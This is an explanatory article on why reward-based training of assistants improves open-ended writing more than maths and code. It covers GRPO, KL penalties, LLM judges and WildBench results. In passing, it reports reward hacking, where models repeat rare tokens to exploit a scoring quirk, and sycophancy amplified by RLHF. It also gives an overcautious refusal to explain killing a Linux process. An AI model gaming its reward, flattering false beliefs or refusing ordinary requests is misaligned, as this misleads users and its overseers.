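# Why training improves assistants more at open-ended conversation than at tasks with correct answers, and what this shows about reward signals

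## How assistants are trained on rewards and how their improvement is measured

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models that predict text. Their developers then train them further, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more common. When the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, or from another language model acting as a judge, the assistant often improves a good deal at writing stories, playing roles and editing text, but hardly at all at mathematics and code. Researchers disagree about why. Such a reward may carry little information about correctness, the model may have reached the limit of what it can solve, or the tests may detect one sort of improvement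 more readily than the other.

### Sampling, scoring and adjusting

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It produces an answer by drawing one token after another, so for any prompt x it defines a probability distribution over answers y. Some answers are likely, but most are extremely unlikely, and the same prompt can yield different answers on different tries. Before further training, the likely continuations may not even look like answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on this training, gives the example of a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The untuned Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the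 further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models could produce the fact, but they differed in which answers were probable.

Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model samples an answer, the answer receives a reward r(x, y), and the update raises or lowers the probability of producing it again. The reward usually applies to the whole response, so a good opening paragraph and a bad closing one receive the same reward. A single reward can also cover several responses. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in conversations with a language model playing the user, and gave one reward to each conversation of up to five exchanges. The procedure never shows the model a better answer than the ones it generated itself.

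Left alone, this process can go too far. A reward for chat quality is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard training against a stand-in tends to find its flaws; Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the scoring happened to favour them. The usual remedy is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point:

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

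Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy (usually the starting model), and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows large when π often gives answers that π_ref would almost never give. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, and developers choose very different values for it, as the examples below show.

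The algorithm that Suh and colleagues used is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and compares each with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = ( r_i − group mean ) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage means a reply scored above the group's mean, and a negative one means it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). Suppose a judge gives four replies the scores 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Adding a point to all four scores would not change the advantages, because they depend only on differences within the group.

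A group of attempts that all earn the same reward gives no training signal. If a program marks four attempts at a maths problem and all four are wrong, or all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the attempts contribute nothing to the update. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

*DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) drew 16 and set β to 0.001, which made the penalty one-fortieth as strong. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Many later projects on mathematical reasoning have dropped the penalty. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to exploit.

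### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a preference reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two answers with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons, and an answer that leads by one point should win about 73%. Language models can make these comparisons instead of people. DeepSeek-AI trained the helpfulness reward for *DeepSeek-R1* on 66,000 pairs compared by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. None of the prompts were reasoning problems.

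Such a score reflects whatever influenced the people comparing the answers. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they worked in, all combined into one number. Correctness affects the score only as far as the comparers noticed it and cared about it. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer can still be wrong, because it is only the better of those on offer and sometimes all of them are wrong.

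An LLM judge is a language model prompted with the conversation, a written rubric and a request for a score, so it needs no collection of comparisons. Suh and colleagues used two judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Each gave a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of the two. The judges also received a summary of the user's goal, which the assistant never received, so their scores could depend on whether the assistant had worked out that goal and met it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares an external judge of this kind with scores from the simulated user itself.

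A judge can penalise a wrong sum only if it catches the mistake, which it may miss, especially when the solution is confident and well organised. Lambert also cites findings that language models are inconsistent evaluators and tend to favour their own writing.

With a mechanical check, a program decides whether an answer earns a reward. In the training behind *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the code had to pass a set of test cases. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and they call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Persuasive writing is unlikely to earn a wrong answer a reward, but the check also misses nearly everything a reader would notice. A right answer passes even if the reasoning behind it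 is bad or nobody can follow it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek-AI trained with rule-based rewards alone, wrote text that was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the two training objectives side by side, leaving out the KL penalty:

expected preference score:  maximise  E[ r(x, y) ]

expected correctness:  maximise  E[ 1{ y = y* } ]

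In the second line, y* is the known answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if the model's answer matches it and 0 otherwise. For code, passing the tests replaces matching the answer. When a judge scores the answer, the first line applies, and r is the score.

The two lines look alike but have to be read differently. When right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the average score is the share of right answers, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 means that the model has gone from solving 40% of its training problems to solving 50%. A preference score is not a share of right answers, and its zero point is arbitrary. A rise of 0.1 means only that the reward model predicts the new answer will beat the old one in 52 or 53 comparisons out of 100.

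### Open-ended tasks and tasks with a correct answer

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers, and which is best depends on what the person asking wants. For his lecture on preferences, for example, Lambert asked two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote about a fish that finds new joys every day in a small round bowl, and the other wrote about a fish with a three-second memory, to which each lap feels new. A reader may well prefer one of the poems, but neither is wrong.

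Computing the Fibonacci number F(50), by contrast, has one correct answer. With F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1 and each later number the sum of the two before it, F(50) is 12,586,269,025. The answer is the same whether a child or a professor asks, and a courteous reply that gets one digit wrong is still wrong. Success on a task with a correct answer depends on problem-solving ability, meaning how often the model can reach the right result.

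Many ordinary requests have both a part with a correct answer and an open-ended part. For example, a family that brings home 4,000 dollars a month might ask for a budget. A spreadsheet can check that the lines add up to no more than 4,000 and that the rent appears at its real amount. The family has to decide whether to give up the second car or the piano lessons, and a good assistant might need to ask. A budget that comes to 4,300 is useless however tactfully it is worded, and one that balances by cutting what the family cares about most is not much better.

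Graders also have to apply a mixture of verifiable and subjective criteria. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. It requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, which anyone with a reference book can verify. It also requires the response to convey intrigue and use engaging language. The two kinds of task therefore differ partly in degree, and a test that puts each conversation in a single category, such as "math" or "creative writing", will hide some of that difference.

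### Accuracy, win rate and checklist satisfaction

Accuracy is the share of problems that a model gets right. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so it is of little use for open-ended conversation.

For open-ended work, researchers often compare two assistants on the same requests and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one of them wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Two equally good assistants each score 50%. The judges may be language models or people who have talked to both assistants. A win rate depends on the opponent, so the same assistant can score 70% against a weak one and 40% against a strong one. It also doesn't show how much better the winner was, because narrow and decisive wins count the same.

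A checklist satisfaction rate grades each response by itself. WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations between people and chatbots, has a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each conversation, 11.4 on average. One question is whether the response acknowledges that the user disliked all but one of several television shows. The satisfaction rate is the share of these criteria that the assistant's responses meet. Suh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether responses met the criteria. None of the three had served as a judge in training, because an assistant can learn to suit the biases of the judge that rewards it.

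These measures can give quite different impressions of the same improvement. In the main WildBench comparison by Suh and colleagues, the best assistant met 61.5% of the criteria, about ten points more than the 51.1% met by the initial assistant, the model before this training. On the same conversations, the best assistant had a win rate of 68.4% over the initial one, which makes the improvement seem larger. Both figures come from the same checklists, but an assistant won a conversation if it met more of the criteria, however small the margin.

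Similar gains in satisfaction rate can come with very different win rates, as two invented cases show. In the first, every conversation has eleven criteria, and the trained assistant meets exactly one more of them than before. Its satisfaction rate rises by nine points and its win rate is 100%. In the second, the assistant goes from meeting none of the criteria to meeting all of them in a tenth of the conversations and is unchanged in the rest. Its satisfaction rate rises by ten points, but its win rate is only 55%, because nine conversations in ten are ties, which count as half a win each.

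Scales also vary, even on one benchmark. Bhaskar and colleagues report a WildBench score that runs from −100 to 100 alongside tests that run from 0 to 100, so ten points cover a twentieth of the WildBench scale and a tenth of the others. A ten-point gain in accuracy means ten more problems solved in every hundred, while a ten-point gain in checklist satisfaction on WildBench means roughly one more criterion met per conversation, which may concern a fact, a format or a tone of voice. A gain of ten points on a writing checklist and two on a mathematics exam therefore does not show that training helped an assistant's writing five times as much.

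## The finding that started the argument

Suh and colleagues found the contrast between kinds of task while studying simulated users. A model in training needs far more practice conversations than people could supply, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Such a user simulator is easy to build but hard to evaluate. In May 2026 Suh and colleagues proposed training one assistant against each simulator, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how well the assistants do with real requests and real people. The simulator that wrote most like a person produced the best assistant. That assistant's advantage was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and was too small to distinguish from chance in maths and coding.

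### The simulated users and the judges

Every assistant in the main comparison started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about three billion parameters. The simulators used a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Suh and colleagues drew on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models. For each conversation, another model wrote a short summary of what the person wanted, such as turning a website into a PDF, and the simulator received this summary as its goal.

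The simplest simulator was the 14B model, instructed to role-play a user who was vague at first, made little effort, sometimes got a spelling or a date wrong, and might not notice an incorrect statement. It wrote the user's whole side of the conversation, including the opening message. Another version began with the real person's opening message. The most elaborate role-play also varied the personality between conversations, so that some users were impatient and others typed carelessly.

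Suh and colleagues built the fine-tuned simulator by training the same 14B model to predict the users' messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It too started with the real first message and continued by itself. Its messages were closer to people's in length, punctuation and frequency of typos. It also ended most conversations where the real person had, which the role-played users almost never did.

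Each assistant trained for about 300 steps. At each step it held five conversations from each of 64 starting points, and GRPO compared the five with one another. In total, each assistant held roughly 100,000 conversations over about three days on eight GPUs.

The two LLM judges gave scores from 0 to 10 using a rubric that covered alignment with the user's intent, usefulness and clarity. They were given the user's goal but no reference answer, and the set-up did not run the assistant's code. The rubric did mention accuracy in its score descriptions. It placed a response with notable inaccuracies at 4 or 5 and required thorough and accurate information for a 10, so a judge that noticed a wrong sum could deduct points for it. Both the rubric and the role-play instructions came from an earlier project called CollabLLM.

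WildChat users ask for code and mathematics as well as stories and essays, and Suh and colleagues did not filter the conversations by subject. Training therefore included both kinds of task, so the assistants' weak results in maths and coding are not obviously due to a lack of such requests.

### How WildBench tests an assistant

The main test was WildBench, whose tasks also come from WildChat. To build it, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a million conversations and removed near-duplicates and any that were toxic, not in English, very short or very long. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each remaining task, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 of the rest at random, keeping the mix of subjects close to WildChat's, and human reviewers helped cut the set to 1,024.

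Each task belongs to one of twelve categories, including creative writing, role playing, editing, planning, maths, and coding and debugging. The categories describe a request's subject, which is a poor guide to how many good answers it has. One user wanted a poetic essay on the G20 summit of more than 1,200 words, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. Another wanted the complete file structure for a text-based business simulation game that would be as realistic as possible, which is a software task with no single correct answer.

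GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklist for each task, and people reviewed the questions. The questions for the G20 essay include whether it is longer than 1,200 words, whether its language is beautiful and poetic, and whether it mentions the role of young people. A word processor could check the length, but the other two questions require a reader's judgement.

An assistant taking the test receives a fixed conversation history of up to four turns and writes one reply. It can't ask the user a question and use the answer. In Suh and colleagues' version of the test, a response that only partly met a criterion failed that criterion.

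### Results on WildBench and with people

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It read the beginnings of real WildChat conversations, in which GPT models had written the earlier replies, and wrote only the next reply. The judges scored that reply on the same rubric. The table shows win rates against the initial assistant for this assistant and for those trained in simulated conversations.

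| Training | Criteria met on WildBench | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Simplest role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played user with real openings and varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Fixed real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | not tested |

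A larger fine-tuned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the share of criteria met to 64.8%. Using a stronger model to role-play the user brought no significant gain. The main result also held for a smaller assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. It met 33.5% of the criteria before training, 36.1% after training with the simplest role-played user, and 42.9% after training with the fine-tuned simulator.

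Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with 283 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant chose to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side, and the participant picked the better reply and explained the choice. The conversation continued from there for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the initial assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user won 50.6%, close to the 50% expected if two assistants are equally good.

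The participants' judgments were thus milder than the WildBench results, though the tasks were different. Participants often described the better assistant as personal, organised and attentive to what they had said earlier. It tended to lose when they wanted a short or strictly formatted reply, and some found its replies too long or too literary.

### The gap between kinds of task

Suh and colleagues compared two of the trained assistants in each WildBench category, one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the other with the simplest role-played user. The first assistant's satisfaction rate was 7.9 percentage points higher over the whole benchmark, 12.9 points higher in creative writing, 11.8 in role playing and 10.2 in editing. It also did better in most of the other categories. The exceptions were maths and coding, where the difference was not statistically significant, although the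 number of conversations in each category was too limited to rule out a small one.

The researchers then sorted the checklist criteria by quality, because the criteria for a single conversation can cover very different qualities. A language model first rewrote all 11,667 criteria in general terms. For example, the question about the disliked television shows became one about respecting an exclusion. A clustering program grouped similar criteria, and the researchers chose nine qualities from the groups, including numerical accuracy, clarity and cultural sensitivity. GPT-5 picked out the criteria that mainly tested each quality. Many criteria fitted none of the nine, so the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis.

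This comparison did include the initial assistant. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator improved most in neutrality and cultural sensitivity, in specificity and detail, and in clarity. It did not change significantly in numerical accuracy, code correctness, or adherence to length and format. An assistant trained with a role-played user improved significantly only in clarity.

### The explanation as an argument

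Suh and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, in a few sentences. Maths and coding tasks tend to have a correct answer, so an assistant's results there depend largely on its problem-solving ability and much less on how it interacts with the user. To do well at an open-ended task, by contrast, an assistant has to adapt to what the user is after as the exchange goes on, and Suh and colleagues call this "precisely what our training signal rewards". Written out in steps, with one that they leave unstated at this point, the argument is:

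1. The judges' scores reward an assistant for accommodating the user's goals over the course of a conversation.
2. Success at an open-ended task depends on accommodating those goals.
3. Success at a task with a correct answer depends largely on problem-solving ability.
4. Training on the judges' scores leaves problem-solving ability about where it was.
5. Therefore, training on those scores improves open-ended work much more than it improves maths and code.

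The conclusion follows only if problem-solving ability stays the same, a premise that Suh and colleagues leave unstated at first. They reach it a little later, from the results on numerical accuracy and code correctness, and word it cautiously. A correct answer is usually more useful than a wrong one, so a reward for usefulness might have improved the assistant's maths as well. For that to happen, the judges would have had to tell right answers from wrong ones often enough, and the assistant would have had to produce some right answers for them to reward.

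The claim about tasks with a correct answer also fits some WildBench tasks better than others. A request to debug a function may well have one right answer, but a request to design a realistic business game has many, and the grader has to consider what the user wanted. If the coding category contains many open-ended requests like this, then accommodating users better should have produced some improvement there too.

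### How well the results fit

The two assistants in the category comparison had the same reward, from the same judges using the same rubric, and differed only in the simulated user. The rubric alone therefore cannot explain why one assistant did so much better than the other at creative writing. The hypothesis also requires that the fine-tuned simulator gave the assistant better practice at accommodating people.

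The judges gave the initial assistant an average of 6.85 out of 10 in conversations with the simplest role-played user. Training with that user raised the average to 8.85, almost level with the 8.87 of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues then had both trained assistants talk to the fine-tuned simulator, which holds back information and writes more ambiguously. The assistant trained with the simplest user averaged 7.29, and the other averaged 8.25. The first had become very good at satisfying a cooperative user, but much of that skill was no use with a more realistic one. Training can evidently raise the reward signal by two points without people noticing any improvement.

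A comparison between two trained assistants also can't show how much either improved. If the initial assistant met 40% of the criteria in maths conversations and both trained assistants met 46%, the gap between the trained assistants would be zero even though training had helped both. The results for numerical accuracy and code correctness make this less likely, since they include the initial assistant and show no significant change. They don't rule it out, because they cover criteria from all sorts of conversations, and a maths conversation has criteria about explanation and layout as well as about the answer.

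Those two headings also cover more than their names suggest. Suh and colleagues give an example criterion for each. For numerical accuracy, it is whether a response breaks down the cost of a computer by component, and for code correctness, whether it includes all the necessary code snippets and explanations. An assistant could meet either criterion by being thorough, without calculating anything difficult or writing better code. The trained assistant did become more specific and detailed, so its scores under both headings might have been expected to rise slightly even if its problem-solving ability had not changed.

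The result for length and format fits the hypothesis least well. If a user asks for an essay with an introduction, three body paragraphs and a conclusion, writing one clearly accommodates the user and requires very little problem solving. Other criteria in this category are harder, such as keeping every tweet between 250 and 280 characters, because language models work with tokens and are poor at counting characters. Even so, the hypothesis predicts some improvement, and there was no significant one.

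The participants' complaints about long replies suggest a reason. The judges may have given higher marks to fuller answers and seldom counted words or paragraphs. If so, the answers improved in qualities that a judge notices while reading, such as detail, tone and clear organisation, but not in those that somebody has to check, such as length, format, numerical accuracy and code correctness. Many open-ended tasks would then involve both kinds of quality, including the G20 essay, which had a minimum of 1,200 words.

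Suh and colleagues also write about accommodating the user over the course of the conversation, which WildBench can hardly test. The assistant writes one reply to a fixed history, and Lin and colleagues report that a little over 20% of the conversations have several turns, so most of the tasks seem to consist of a single request. An assistant does well by reading that request closely, including what it implies, and answering it fully.

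Training on fixed conversations was enough to teach this. The assistant that never talked to a simulated user, and was scored only on single replies, met 61.0% of the criteria on WildBench, against 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and won 49.3% of their direct comparisons. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours the first assistant because its training had the same format as the test. When both assistants held whole conversations, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with all five simulated users, but only by between 0.09 and 0.22 points out of 10. Its win rate in Suh and colleagues' human study also tended to rise in later turns, which gives some support to the idea that longer conversations matter, though the estimates for single turns are imprecise. The contrast between kinds of task appeared on WildBench, however, and there accommodation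 within one reply could account for all of the gain in open-ended work.

Older results on WildBench show that training on preferences does not always raise scores for creative tasks more than scores for maths and coding. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On their scale, the further training raised the score for creative tasks from 43.6 to 50.6. Maths and data analysis also rose by seven points, from 17.0 to 24.0, and coding rose by nearly ten, from 22.0 to 31.8. The comparison with Suh and colleagues' results is imperfect. Lin and colleagues used a single judge to give each response an overall mark with the checklist as a guide, so a clearer explanation of a wrong solution might have earned a better mark. Their model is also more than twice the size of Suh and colleagues' model.

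*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a follow-up study from October 2026, repeated part of the experiment. It reports WildBench results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant before and after training with several simulators. The assistant met 28.8% of the criteria before training and between 39.8% and 41.4% afterwards, a gain similar to the one Suh and colleagues found. The choice of simulator mattered much less than in their study. With the same external judge supplying the reward, the assistant reached 39.8% with a role-played user and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one. Suh and colleagues had found 37.8% and 42.9% for a 1.5B assistant, with a role-played user that also opened with the real first message. The simulators, the judge and the length of the conversations all differed between the studies, so it is hard to say why the gap shrank. The category figures from Suh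 and colleagues also measure the gap between role-played and fine-tuned simulators, so they might look quite different in the newer set-up, but the follow-up does not break its results down by category.

The choice of judge had a much larger effect. When a 3-billion-parameter judge replaced the 14-billion-parameter one, training with the role-played user took the assistant only to 32.5%, about a third of the gain with the larger judge. This supports the part of the hypothesis that ties improvement to the reward signal, but it leaves open whether the weaker judge missed factual errors, failures to meet the user's needs, or both.

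Nobody has tested with people whether these assistants improved more at open-ended conversation than at tasks with correct answers. Suh and colleagues limited their human study to writing because participants might disclose private information in an unrestricted conversation, and because most people cannot judge a specialised task such as Python programming. The study confirms that training with the fine-tuned simulator improved open-ended work, but it included no maths or coding for comparison.

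Researchers can test both kinds of task with human users. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine existing assistants, about half for help with competition-style maths problems and half for help writing a document. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10, and those working on maths also submitted a final solution, which the researchers could compare with the known answer. Ratings differed between assistants in maths, where GPT-4o was rated highest, but in writing all but the two weakest models received similar ratings. A similar study could therefore detect an improvement in maths if training produced one.

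The maths conversations also suggest that interaction may matter for tasks with correct answers. In 12 of the 34 cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one person reached the correct answer. Part of the difference must come from the people, who knew different amounts of mathematics, and part from chance variation in the assistant's replies. But a tutor that identifies what a student has misunderstood may also help more students reach the right answer, even if it is no better at solving the problem itself. WildBench tests a single reply to a fixed request, with no student involved. Dou and colleagues spent about 10,000 dollars on their conversations and ratings, and a similar study of one assistant before and after training would test the contrast directly.

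## The view that gains follow what the reward scores

The simplest explanation for the contrast is the reward rather than the nature of the tasks. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so an assistant improves at whatever distinguishes its high-scoring answers from its low-scoring ones. If the judges' scores depended heavily on tone, detail and relevance, and only slightly on whether a sum was right, stories and edits would improve and maths would not. A different reward would produce a different pattern, even with the same model and requests.

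*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) described an "objective mismatch" in RLHF. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to choose actions, but better predictions do not always lead to better choices. In RLHF, nothing in the mathematics links the reward model, the training of the assistant and the benchmarks that test it, such as GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Yet developers commonly took a rising reward to mean that the model was improving. The reward models of the time agreed with at most 60% to 75% of the human comparisons held back for testing. In one example of the mismatch, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. The position paper did not work out which abilities a given reward would raise, but a short calculation can do so for an idealised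 version of the training.

### How a reward changes the mix of answers

Consider a single prompt. The starting model gives each possible answer y a probability π_ref(y), and training looks for the distribution π that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

E[ r(y) ] − b · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here b is the strength of the penalty (the β of the earlier formula). Now define a new distribution π* by multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/b):

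π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/b ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = b · log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + b · log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

b · log Z − b · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best result that training could reach. π* changes only the proportions of the original answers, so an answer whose original probability was zero stays at zero. With b = 2, for example, if one answer scores two points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

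The effect on any measurable property of the answers follows from this. Let f(y) be the property, such as the number of words, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write s for 1/b, which grows as the penalty weakens. The average of f under π* is

E_s[ f ] = Σ π_ref(y) · f(y) · exp( s·r(y) ) / Σ π_ref(y) · exp( s·r(y) )

Differentiating exp(s·r(y)) with respect to s brings down a factor of r(y), above and below the line, and the quotient rule then gives

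d E_s[ f ] / ds = E_s[ f·r ] − E_s[ f ] · E_s[ r ] = Cov_s( f, r )

As the penalty weakens, the average of f changes at a rate equal to the covariance between f and the reward, over the answers the model gives at that point. A property becomes more common if answers with it tend to score above average, and less common if they tend to score below.

For a yes-or-no property the covariance takes a simpler form. Suppose that a share p of the answers have the property and earn R₁ on average, while the others earn R₀. Then E[ f·r ] is p·R₁, E[ f ] is p, and E[ r ] is p·R₁ + (1−p)·R₀, so

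Cov( f, r ) = p·R₁ − p·( p·R₁ + (1−p)·R₀ ) = p(1−p) · ( R₁ − R₀ )

The factor p(1−p) depends on what fraction of the model's answers have the property. It is largest when half of them do and zero when none or all of them do. The reward gap, R₁ − R₀, depends on the scoring and includes every reason why one group of answers scores higher than the other. For example, if a judge gives credit for certain details but not for length, and longer answers contain more of those details, they will score higher on average and training will make answers longer.

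Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) published the covariance result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, writing β for 1/b, to explain why training on preferences can make assistants agree more often with users' false beliefs. They also give an exact version for any finite penalty: the total change in f is the covariance of f with exp(r/b) over the original answers, divided by Z. Because of the exponential, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh many ordinary ones when the penalty is weak, so the direction of change may reverse as the penalty weakens. The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the model can adjust its answers to each prompt separately, neither of which is true of real training.

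### A worked example

When a property adds a fixed number of points d to the score and affects it in no other way, p grows logistically at the rate p(1−p)·d. The odds p/(1−p) then increase by a factor of exp(d/b). The figures below are illustrative and use 1/b = 0.5.

| Property of the answer | Share before | Extra points | Factor on the odds | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a detail the user gave earlier | 50% | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
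| Correct solution, scored by a judge who cannot check it | 5% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.3% |
| Correct solution, scored by a mechanical check | 5% | 10 | 148 | 89% |
| Correct solution that the model never produces | 0% | 10 | 148 | 0% |

When the judge provides the reward, attention to the user improves by 32 percentage points and correctness by little more than one. When a mechanical check provides it, the same training with the same penalty raises correctness from the same 5% starting rate to 89%. The first two rows alone are therefore not enough to conclude that conversation is easier to teach than mathematics.

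Part of the contrast also comes from the two properties' different starting rates. If the judge gave three extra points for a correct solution, the same as for using the detail, correct solutions would rise from 5% to only 19%. If it gave half a point but the model already solved half the problems, they would rise from 50% to 56%. A small reward gap and a low starting rate each limit improvement, and the second row of the table has both.

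Half a point is a natural figure to choose because it is the smallest possible difference between the rewards for two conversations. Suh and colleagues averaged whole-number scores from two judges, so a half-point difference means that one judge gave one more point. Whether correct solutions really earned so little depends on how well the judges could recognise them.

### What a judge can check without the answer

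The rubric that the judges used allowed for a much larger gap, since it placed a response with notable inaccuracies about five points below a perfect one. But a judge can deduct points only for errors it catches, and it will sometimes deduct them from correct solutions by mistake. The average gap is therefore

points deducted × ( share of wrong answers marked down − share of right answers marked down )

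*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports how well a judge graded solutions to school math problems from GSM8K. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's success rates on right and on wrong answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with neither a reference answer nor supporting knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer. The difference in brackets above equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a five-point deduction would produce a gap of about 1.5 points in the first case and 4.2 in the second. On problems where the judge's verdict is close to a guess, the gap would be close to zero, whatever the rubric requires.

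How well a judge can grade answers to a problem depends largely on whether it could solve the problem itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge that cannot answer a question can be trusted to grade answers to it. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had analysts label each response correct or incorrect. The finance questions were new, and each took about an hour to write. Language models then graded the same responses. The table shows how well three of them agreed with the analysts.

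| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly | The same wrongly answered questions, with a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Yi 1.5 34B, a weaker judge, agreed with the analysts about equally little on both sets of questions. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference, agreement on the questions it had got wrong rose only from 0.21 to 0.24. A model's reference can contain the same error it is meant to help the judge catch. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question was about a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, calculated an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area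 is 3, so a judge relying on that reference would have marked down every correct solution.

Judges without a reference answer tend to err by giving wrong answers too much credit, according to work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). If a judge passes nearly everything, right and wrong solutions get nearly the same score.

Unlike correctness, tone, detail and relevance can be judged from the conversation itself. A judge can see that a user asked for a sad ending and that the story ends happily, without having to write the story. Suh and colleagues also gave their judges a summary of the user's goal, which works somewhat like an answer key for an open-ended request but might only repeat the question for a maths problem. The judges therefore had the information they needed to score accommodation, but had to work out correctness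 for themselves.

A reference answer would not have served both purposes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that giving the judge a reference summary led it to flag correct sentences in other summaries, apparently because they differed from the reference. The effect was small enough to depend on the scoring method, but it is still plausible that, as the paper concludes, a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and harms when many are.

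Small models grade mathematics well when they are given the correct answer. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges, always with the reference answer, and the best judged 92% to 97% of maths solutions correctly. These figures somewhat overstate the judges' skill, because the two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% and 82% of the GSM8K problems. A judge that approved every solution on that benchmark would therefore have been right about 89% of the time. Phi-4, the best judge of correctness, ranked only ninth at rating whole conversations, so a developer cannot assume that a judge chosen for one job will do the other well.

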